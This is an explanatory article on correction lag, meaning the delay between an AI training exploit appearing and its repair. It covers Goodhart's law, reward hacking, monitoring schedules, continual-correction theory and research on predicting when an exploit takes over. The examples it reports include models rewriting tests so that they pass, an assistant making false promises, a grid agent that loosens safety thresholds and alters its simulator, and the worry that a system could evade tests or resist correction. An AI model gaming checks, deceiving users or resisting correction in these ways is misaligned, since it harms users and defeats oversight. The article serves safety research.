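# Correction Lag: The Delay Between the Discovery of an Exploit and the Repair of the Proxy

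## Proxies, exploits and the stages of a correction

Correction lag is the time between the first use of an exploit and the moment a working repair is in force. Developers train and judge AI systems on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. These systems often pick up exploits, which are behaviours that raise the score without serving the goal. A repair is a change to the proxy, the environment or the system itself that stops the exploit from raising the score or from occurring. One hopeful view, supported by a formal argument, is that imperfect proxies do little harm as long as people keep correcting them. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how long each correction takes.

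### What an optimizer does to a proxy

Proxies are much older than machine learning. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth notes that we care about education and measure test scores, or care about health and count steps. People usually rely on a proxy because measuring the goal itself takes too much work or money. OpenAI explained in 2022 that it wanted its language models to give helpful and accurate answers, but people can judge this only by checking each answer carefully. The company therefore trained a second model to predict human preferences and used the predictions as the score. Developers use automatic graders for mathematics and code for similar reasons. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfect grader is often too expensive or technically infeasible, so developers use a cheaper one that makes mistakes.

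An optimizer is anything that searches for high proxy scores, such as a training algorithm, a deployed AI agent, or a person trying to earn a bonus. A very simple optimizer draws several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Training algorithms search much harder, and proxies tend to become unreliable under hard search.

Neth gives a small example in which happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter equally, so true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. Happiness is easier to measure, so x alone serves as the proxy. Both start at 3, for a true value of 6. An optimizer that first uses the spare resources can raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which raises true value to about 6.6. After that, every gain in happiness requires reducing beauty. The search ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, so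 true value has fallen to 4.25 even though the proxy rose the whole way. Correcting the proxy when happiness reached 3.6 would have kept true value at about 6.6.

The damage also depends on the starting point. When the same search starts from 2 of each, it ends slightly better than it began, because there was less beauty to lose. Neth uses this case to argue that maximizing a proxy does not always leave people worse off.

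### Goodhart's law: noisy proxies and exploited ones

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

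In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for high scores selects partly for luck. If goal and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, a candidate who scores four points above average on the proxy can be expected to be only two points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild. Unless extreme luck is much more common than extreme merit, harder selection still brings more of the goal, though less than the scores suggest.

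The extremal variant appears when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure in a way that cuts its connection to the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades without teaching them anything. The adversarial variant involves another agent with goals of its own. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

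*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads this list as separating benign drift from optimization that seeks the gap between proxy and goal. This is the right distinction for timing corrections. A noisy proxy's errors stay roughly constant, so people can estimate them once and allow for them, but an exploited proxy's errors multiply because the search keeps returning to whatever scores well. The four variants do not fit neatly into the two groups, however, since a strong search can reach extreme conditions without anyone wanting to cheat.

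### How training turns a grader's mistake into a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them with training tasks, describe its parts. The environment is the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. It might be a code repository containing a bug, where the model can edit files and run commands. Each attempt at the task is also called a rollout. A grader scores the attempt, for example by running the repository's tests, and the score is the reward.

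In a training step, the algorithm collects a batch of attempts, compares their rewards and adjusts the model's weights so that the better-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Egashira and colleagues used 64 arithmetic problems per step with four attempts at each, for up to 500 steps, or up to 128,000 attempts in total. Their algorithm compared each attempt with the others on the same problem, so an attempt that was the only one of the four to earn a reward was strongly reinforced, while four equal rewards gave no basis for adjusting the weights.

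This comparison works just as well on exploits. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that solve the bug-fixing task by looking up later versions of the repository that contain the fix. The tests pass, the attempt earns a reward, and the next model is a little more likely to look up the answer. Reward hacking is the use of exploits by a model trained with reinforcement learning. The interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment.

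Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback. A rollback removes an exploit only if the checkpoint was saved before the model learned it. The rollback also leaves the proxy unchanged, so further training on that proxy can teach the model the same exploit again.

Egashira and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters by deliberately adding mistakes to a perfect grader for sums of decimal numbers. When the grader flipped some rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good as with the perfect grader. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model started its answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its improvement stalled. With "python", it began to write imitation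 code and make up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, gives accuracies of 85.6% with the clean grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The grader's error rate at the start of training predicted these results poorly. In another experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed the tolerance so that the grader accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The narrower grader made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them steadily towards over- or underestimates.

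Random error can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite one model, Llama-3.1-8B, that collapsed when experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although theory predicted that this much error would only slow learning.

Not every mistake that a model could exploit becomes a habit. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. The model uses the same weights for all the problems, so the grader's rejection of an answer on many problems outweighed its reward on one. When all 64 problems had the same acceptable wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but the runs varied so much that this small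 rise could be chance. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Errors that are rewarded across many tasks are therefore the first concern.

Once an exploit starts to succeed, that success can make it more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this with two quantities: p, the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and q, the share of those accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of attempts that are both accepted and correct is then p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward rises by a third, but correct answers fall from 54% of attempts to 40%. The paper also shows that, other things equal, a larger q adds to the pressure that makes q grow, because the model learns from its own attempts.

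### The four parts of the lag

In an invented example, a company retrains its customer-service assistant every week. The proxy is the share of conversations that customers do not reopen within 48 hours. On 2 March the assistant tells a customer that a specialist will call within three days, although no call is planned. The customer waits for the call instead of reopening the conversation, so the conversation counts as resolved and training begins to favour such promises.

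| Part of the lag | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 2 March: the exploit first earns a reward | 23 March: a manager notices complaints about missing calls | 21 days |
| Diagnosis delay | 23 March | 27 March: engineers trace the promises to the 48-hour rule | 4 days |
| Repair delay | 27 March | 3 April: a corrected score and a retrained assistant pass their checks | 7 days |
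| Rollout delay | 3 April | 13 April: the new assistant serves every customer | 10 days |

The correction lag is 42 days. Rollout takes ten of them because the company stages it, giving the new version to a small share of customers first and widening the release only after checks. The lag ends only when a repair works. If the retrained assistant turned out to promise a letter instead of a call, the lag would not have ended on 13 April.

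Economists have long divided lags like this into stages. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, split the delay in correcting an economy into the time before anyone recognizes the need for action, the time from recognition to action, and the time before the action has an effect. The four-part version divides the middle stage into diagnosis and repair, since a team may know that something is wrong well before it knows why. Friedman also warned that corrections with long and variable lags can make economic swings worse.

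### Two discoveries and two clocks

An exploit is discovered twice, first by the optimizer and later, if at all, by people. The optimizer discovers it only in the limited sense that its search produces the behaviour and the proxy rewards it, which requires no awareness or intent. The common description of a correction as running from discovery to repair is therefore ambiguous. In the example, the two discoveries are 21 days apart. A company that counted from the second, on 23 March, would report a correction time of three weeks, half the true figure, and could improve its record by noticing problems later.

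The clock should therefore start on 2 March. Friedman's division also begins with the need for action, not its recognition. Engineers who run large online services have a similar rule. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* measures time to detect from when customers first feel the impact, even if monitoring missed it. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* measures recovery time from the start of customer impact until someone mitigates it, with a target of under 30 minutes. The clock for an exploit may need to start even earlier, because its first use may come during training, before there are any customers.

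That early start is hard to observe while it happens, because a rising reward looks like success. In a training run on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) records a proxy reward that climbed steadily from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward hovered near zero. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with only the training record and the grader's verdicts cannot tell a run in which the grader accepted errors from one in which it accepted none, however complete the record is. The monitor needs outside information about which answers are correct, which can come from an audit or from a reader who knows the task and looks through some of the attempts. Detection delay depends heavily on how soon somebody does this.

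While people work through the four stages, the exploit keeps spreading. Its growth rate is the rate at which its share of behaviour grows while nothing opposes it. Suppose the false promise appears in one reply in a thousand on 2 March and its share doubles every week. It is in 0.8% of replies by the time the manager notices, and in about 6% when the repair reaches everyone. If its share doubles every three days instead and the company works just as quickly, the false promise reaches about half of all replies around 1 April, before the engineers have finished the repair.

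The growth of an exploit during training is measured in steps, while people work in hours and days. When Egashira and colleagues set their grader to accept near misses, it was rewarding almost every attempt by about step 50 of 500. If each step took two minutes, people would have less than two hours to notice.

Whether a correction loop is fast enough depends on what is at stake. The company can phone the customers who waited for a call, apologize and help them, so 42 days may be tolerable. The same delay would be much harder to accept if an assistant were giving dangerous medical advice, because changing its score later would not undo the injuries. Anyone who runs or judges a correction loop needs to know how fast the exploit grows, how long the correction takes and how much damage is done in the meantime.

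## The argument that continual correction is enough

People who expect continual correction to work do not think a proxy has to be perfect. A flawed proxy can do good at first and harm later, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, so people can keep the gain if they replace the proxy in time. The new proxy can also be flawed, as long as someone replaces it before it does much harm.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* turns this idea into a plan for AI systems about as capable as human experts. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many different methods. When an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, return to an earlier checkpoint, change the training and try again. They keep monitoring after release. The hypothesis is that this process will probably produce a model with no remaining warning signs after a fairly small number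 of rounds. Such a model is then hypothesized to be very likely aligned, meaning it pursues what its developers intend. The essay cites an early example in which tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to the training partially fixed it.

Some researchers think the record so far is encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike recalls that early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning hacked tests and deceived people, but he argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Neither trend shows whether the next correction will come in time. Answering that question requires a model that explicitly includes the time between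 corrections.

### When nobody updates the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a human who can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The human cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy can include only J of these attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes the proxy.

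If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because an omitted attribute's lowest possible value may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. (Formally, for every level u, the feasible states with a true value of at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) Diminishing returns typically produce this situation. Under these conditions, optimizing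 any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human worse off than at the start, however the robot does it.

### How often people must check, and how far the system may move

In the interactive version of the model, the human checks the world at intervals of length δ. At each check, the human sees everything that has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Frequent checks are not enough by themselves. A robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, however short the interval between checks. Against the worst possible robot, the human's best option is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

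Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise the proxy. They also assume that value and resource use change smoothly, without increasing returns. Correction then improves the world under four conditions:

- The proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value that a little more of the attribute adds, divided by the resources it uses. The proxy weighs these attributes as the human does and treats the others as fixed at their current levels.
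- Every attribute in the proxy is strictly more sensitive than every attribute outside it.
- The robot's top speed v, multiplied by the interval δ, is less than r. Here r is the radius of a region around the current state in which every efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value.
- The robot does not stop the human from changing the proxy or switching it off.

The third condition, vδ < r, sets the deadline. It guarantees that the world stays better throughout each interval than it was at the last check. The human can continue until an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the least sensitive attribute in the proxy. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the world may still be well short of the best achievable one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people could reach the best world if the robot could also hold all the omitted attributes constant, but they regard such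 a robot as hard to build.

### A worked example with two attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. A version with two attributes is enough to show the timing. Suppose a video site values ad revenue (R) and community well-being (W) equally, so true value is R + W. Users' limited attention requires that R² + W² ≤ 100, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The site starts with R = 2.8 and W = 9.6, which uses all the available attention.

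The sensitivities are 1/(2R) and 1/(2W), or about 0.18 for revenue and 0.05 for well-being, so revenue is the right proxy at first. The recommender then moves along the curve of possible combinations at one unit of distance per week.

| Week | Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.40 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 14.07 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 13.52 |
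| 10 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.42 |
| 13 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.00 |

If the company checks every week, it can stop the recommender in week 5, when true value is very close to its maximum. If it first checks in week 13, it will already have lost more than it gained. A recommender that moved twice as fast would halve all these times.

The safe interval also shrinks as the site improves, so a schedule that was safe early on can become too slow even if the optimizer does not speed up. At the start, r is about 9.6 units, so the company can wait more than nine weeks and still be better off than when it began. By week 4, r has fallen to about two units. A company that checked every four weeks would find in week 4 that revenue was still the more sensitive attribute, might reasonably leave the proxy alone, and would find in week 8 that true value had fallen.

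In the model, replacing the proxy takes no time once the human decides to do it. A real company has to fit diagnosis, repair and rollout into the same time allowance. Suppose the video site checks every week but needs six weeks to replace the proxy, and leaves the recommender running during that time. It notices the fall in true value in week 6 and replaces the proxy in week 12. By then true value is about 10.8, well below where it started. Checking daily would hardly help this company, because replacing the proxy would still take six weeks.

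The human in the model also has the unusual advantage of knowing how much of every attribute there is and how much each one matters. Yet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure. Their result shows that correction can work when people can see what the proxy misses, but it leaves open whether they can.

### How bad an uncorrected proxy really is

The danger may be smaller than the model implies, because the model lets the robot trade any attribute against any other. Many things that people value rise and fall together, at least in situations that are easy to reach. A weak recommender may have no better way to earn ad revenue than to show videos people are glad to have watched, which also helps the community. It takes more skill to separate revenue from well-being, for example by finding videos that people cannot stop watching but later regret.

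On this view, each level of capability allows a certain margin of error in the proxy. An AI system whose proxy is within that margin does roughly what people want. The margin shrinks as systems become more capable, but methods for learning what people want may also improve. Whether proxies stay good enough depends on which changes faster, and nobody can settle that from the model alone. If the objection holds, people have more time than the video example suggests, but they still need to use it, because a proxy that worked well for one system may fail for the next.

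*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is more pessimistic about leaving a proxy alone. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers put an impractically large amount of information into the score. One condition is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is clearly too strict, but a second theorem relaxes it by grouping similar outcomes.

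Marklund and colleagues describe an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could rule out this behaviour once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

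That is a good reason to correct proxies continually. People watching the system can respond to the failures that actually occur, and the system can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. But the theorem covers only scores that stay fixed, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when updating the scores would prevent a catastrophe. In the grid example, the outcome would depend largely on whether someone noticed the altered simulator before the blackout.

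### Why low stakes limit the total loss

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano considers an AI system that makes a long series of decisions while its developers keep retraining it. He calls the situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain matters. The definition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

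Let T be the number of decisions and ρ the most that any one decision can change total value, assuming good decisions afterwards. Let d (Christiano's k) be the number of decisions that pass before training incorporates new data. The goal is to keep the system's total loss relative to an aligned system within a constant multiple of ρd√T.

Because ρ measures each decision on the assumption that later ones are good, the total loss is the sum of the losses from the separate decisions. Retraining limits those losses. When the system meets a new kind of situation, it may decide badly for a while, but the bad decisions enter the training data and the next update makes them less likely. The system can lose at most ρd before retraining catches up. The √T comes from a standard result about learning from a stream of data. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision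 shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that no decision can cost more than $1 and that 100 decisions pass before training catches up. If the constant is 1, the limit on total cost after 10,000 decisions is $10,000, or $1 per decision, which the $1 maximum already guarantees. After 100 million decisions the limit is $1 million, or one cent per decision. Doubling the delay doubles the limit. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit would be too high to be useful for any realistic number of decisions.

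Mathematicians have proved the √T result for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima for training to get stuck in. Neural networks do have them, but Christiano expects a similar result to hold, at least relative to the best model that training can find. He says he would change his mind if experiments produced evidence against this.

A more important assumption for correcting proxies is that the developers train on a perfect objective. Christiano assumes this to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a model follow it reliably. The limit therefore covers the losses that occur while a model learns from a good proxy. If the proxy rewards an exploit, faster retraining only makes the model learn the exploit sooner. Small stakes also do not guarantee that people will notice a problem. Christiano warns that things could get worse through thousands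 of small changes, none of which people understand.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it would take to rely on this argument in practice. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Training continues while the agent is in use, and a debate between AI systems assesses each of its actions.

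The developers would have to show that the agent rarely makes mistakes, that its error rate stays below a limit between updates, and that errors at that rate could not add up to an unacceptable outcome even if each had the worst possible effect. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. They expected that getting human judgements that are good enough, and free of biases the judges share, would be among the hardest problems.

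### Correction as steering

Beren Millidge goes further and argues that AI systems which keep learning will need continual correction however well they start out. His essay, *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. He compares the usual approach to sending a rocket to Mars by launching it at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and small variations in thrust would make it miss by millions of kilometres. Space missions succeed because engineers measure how far the rocket has strayed and use thrusters to correct its course.

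Feedback of this kind works even if the starting point is somewhat wrong and nobody fully understands the system. The controller can also be much simpler than what it controls. A thermostat keeps a house warm without any model of how heat moves through it. Millidge hopes that fairly simple AI systems could help control much more capable ones in the same way.

Such a loop needs a target, sensors that measure the distance from it, and ways to move the system reliably toward it. For AI models, the sensors might be safety tests and tools for examining a model's internals, and the changes might come from further training. The loop also has to be fast. Millidge notes that a long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable, which engineers can check for with delay equations. But unlike rocket engineers, AI developers can pause the system between rounds of improvement for as long as the checks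 take.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that rocket engineers know where Mars is, whereas AI developers have only a vague target and no reliable way to measure how close a model is to it. One argued that developers with such a measure could train on it directly and would hardly need control theory. They are right that measurement matters, since correcting towards a bad measure leads to the wrong place. But people can still correct a proxy with checks that are too slow or expensive to replace it, such as an expert spending a day on a few dozen answers. Another commenter worried that a system might accept correction only while it is too weak to resist, in which case pausing it would stop working when people needed it most.

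### What to check

Someone who wants to rely on continual correction has to establish four things about the particular loop:

1. People notice exploits. Someone has to measure what the proxy leaves out, often enough to see when the score and the goal come apart.
2. Repairs work. The exploit has to stop, and not just stop showing up in tests. Anthropic warns that each round of testing and retraining slightly favours models that can evade the tests. With only two or three kinds of test and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to produce one.
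3. Correction outpaces growth. The whole correction lag has to fit into the time before the exploit does more harm than people can accept. That time can shrink when the optimizer becomes faster or more capable.
4. Nothing irreparable happens in between. The worst thing the system could do before the repair has to be something that people can put right or afford to lose. A low average loss does not establish this.

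## Measuring how fast an exploit takes over a training run

Whether a correction comes in time depends partly on how fast the exploit spreads. In reinforcement learning, an exploit usually goes through two phases, discovery and amplification. During discovery, it is so rare that many training steps contain no example of it. This phase can take a long time and depends heavily on luck. During amplification, the model earns rewards from the exploit in nearly every step and uses it in a growing share of its attempts. This phase often lasts only a few dozen steps, and its length largely determines how often people need to check a run.

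### Discovery

Suppose each attempt has probability p of containing the exploit. The chance that at least one of n attempts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 0.001, the chance is 1.6% for 16 attempts and 6.2% for 64. A training step usually covers several problems, which raises the chance. With 16 problems and 16 attempts at each, a step has a 23% chance of including the exploit, so the first example appears after about four steps on average.

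Such a run would take almost 4,000 steps, on average, to find an exploit that occurs once in a million attempts. But large developers make far more attempts. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) mentions a model called Beam whose developer used more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. In a run of that size, a one-in-a-million exploit would occur about 100 times even if training never reinforced it.

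Earlier training can also change p. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and its tests in another. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the puzzle or rewriting the tests so that they always passed. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues then reran the training with an extra stage at the start, in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. About 1.2% of those solutions, fewer than 200, tampered with the files, and the filter had kept them because they passed the tests. These examples were enough for several models that had previously ignored the loophole to learn to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At their peak, two of them used it in 80–90% of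 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B received the same examples but stayed near zero, so early exposure to an exploit does not guarantee that it will spread.

### Amplification

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for how any measurable trait of a model's answers changes during training. Each training step multiplies the probability of every possible answer by a factor, which is above one for answers that become more likely. The trait's average changes by the covariance between the trait and that factor. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

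For an exploit, which an attempt either contains or does not, the formula becomes simple. Let x be the exploit's share of attempts. Let a be the average factor for attempts with the exploit minus the average factor for attempts without it. The share then changes in one step by

a · x · (1 − x).

If a stays constant, x roughly follows a logistic curve. The share grows exponentially at first, rises fastest at 50% and levels off as the exploit takes over. This a is the growth rate. On a logistic curve the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), rise by a at every step, so the number of steps from a share x₀ to a share x₁ is

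t = [ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀))] / a.

At a rate of 0.1 per step, an exploit goes from 0.1% to 50% of attempts in about 69 steps, and from 5% to 50% in about 29. For the first 40 of those 69 steps, it appears in fewer than one attempt in 20.

The Price equation also covers traits that the grader never rewards, as long as they tend to accompany rewarded ones. A trait that never occurs cannot grow. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correctness, and tracked how far wrong suggestions swayed it. The changes they estimated with the equation closely matched the measured changes over 100 steps. The equation is true by definition, so the experiment tested whether a limited sample is enough to use it, and about 2,000 responses per step were.

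Real curves are less regular than the logistic one, and some level off early. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues put tampering into 5% of the examples that Qwen2.5-3B imitated, and the model's exploit rate settled at about 19%. When 10% or 20% of the examples contained tampering, the exploit started earlier and its rate settled at roughly half of attempts.

### Measured growth rates

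Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives figures for estimating a. The company asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own 100-step training run. The table leaves out a sixth word, "whisper", because about 84% of the stories already contained it before training. The growth rates in the last column assume a logistic curve from the start of training.

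| Rewarded word | Share before training | Steps to 50% | Implied growth rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The rare words probably grew faster than the table suggests, because their runs include a longer discovery phase. Prime Intellect reports that they took off in the same way as the common words, only later. The starting shares are also rough, since the lowest three correspond to seeing a word once, twice and three times in 640 samples.

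In other runs, the secret word was "silver" and the model also had to follow explicit writing rules. Once the word began to spread, the share of answers containing it rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect says such an experiment costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes. If the 30 minutes cover all 100 steps, the rise took about six minutes.

The speed depended on how hard the real task was. "Silver" reached 50% at step 38 when the model had to follow every rule to earn any task reward, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model was already perfect, and 77 when the model was still steadily improving. Training compares attempts with one another, so when they all score the same on the task, only the secret word separates them. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, as a safeguard, but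 the exploit grew more readily because the rule made the task harder.

A growth rate measured on one set of tasks may therefore be wrong for another, and it may jump during a run when the model masters its tasks or gets stuck. A jump in the variation between rewards would come too late to serve as a warning. Prime Intellect found that the variation due to the secret word peaked within two steps of when half the answers contained it, and x(1 − x) also peaks at 50%.

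### How often an evaluation catches the rise

Suppose a team reads 60 of the model's attempts at each evaluation. By the discovery formula, it has a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that makes up 5% of attempts, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that makes up 0.1%. So the team can count on noticing the exploit only once it reaches about 5% of attempts. At a growth rate of 0.1, the exploit will make up half of attempts 29 steps later.

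| Evaluation every | Chance that an evaluation falls between 5% and 50% | Highest possible share at the first evaluation after 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100% | 13% |
| 50 steps | 59% | 89% |
| 100 steps | 29% | 99.9% |

A team that evaluates every 100 steps will usually find an exploit only after it has taken over. A team that evaluates every 50 steps still has about a 40% chance of missing the rise. If the exploit grew at 0.2 per step, the rise would take half as long as the original 29 steps, and the same 50-step schedule would miss it about 70% of the time.

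### SimHack: predicting onset before a run

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most extensive measurements, with step-by-step records of 325 training runs and 19.3 million attempts in all. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two planted loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt named but did not show the function that would test the solution, so the model could write its own version that always passed. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn the reward by returning the answers to only those tests. The researchers kept a full set of tests for each problem, so they could tell exploits from real solutions.

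One definition of onset is the first training step at which at least half of sampled attempts use an exploit. This is convenient for comparing runs, but the exploit is already common by then, and a run whose exploit rate settles at 40% never reaches onset.

Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploits the loophole more often before training can take substantially longer to reach onset than one that exploits it less often. The logistic formula allows this because the time to reach a given share depends on the starting share only through a logarithm, but is inversely proportional to the growth rate. For example, an exploit that starts at 5% and grows at 0.05 per step needs 59 steps to reach half, while one that starts at 0.5% and grows at 0.2 per step needs 26.

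The growth rate in turn depends on the recipe, meaning the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. Two common choices brought onset forward:

- **More attempts per problem.** Extra attempts make it likelier that training discovers a rare exploit and reinforces it. Onset is counted in steps, though, and a step with 64 attempts per problem contains four times as many attempts as a step with 16. Some of the difference may come from that alone.
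- **Easy problems first.** This order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. Deng and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but it fits Prime Intellect's result for tasks that were nearly impossible.

SimHack is a small simulator of this process. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, uses the exploit or does something else. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, since a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these adjustments from ten real runs of the smaller model. They then predicted onset for the larger model under eight recipes, using only attempts sampled from that model before training.

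SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, with an average error of 23.5%. Onset evidently varies a great deal by chance, even between runs of the same recipe. Both methods had zero error for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because its runs never reached onset and Deng and colleagues scored such runs at their last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, still about half the error from using real runs.

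Unusually early onsets matter more for safety than typical ones, and SimHack predicted them only slightly better than the five real runs did. It scored 0.079 on predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, against 0.083 for the real runs (lower is better). With 32 attempts per problem, SimHack did much worse than the real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four hand-designed problem orders, then trained the larger model on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and the models solved slightly more problems without the exploit before onset. These orders nearly double the time available but leave the loophole in place. Judging by the computing time, the larger model's runs lasted about 12 hours on average, at a little under four minutes per step. The delay therefore gives a team some extra hours, which is enough if it is watching the run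 but of little use otherwise.

These numbers may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and train on many kinds of task. Each planted loophole also worked on every problem in its set, and Li and colleagues found that a grader's mistakes are most likely to become habits under that condition. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a harder test, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to exploit from one coding problem to another. Other models may, so exploits could spread faster in them. SimHack also needs examples that someone has already labelled as exploits, so it cannot forecast one that nobody has recognized.

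### Habits that spread beyond one exploit

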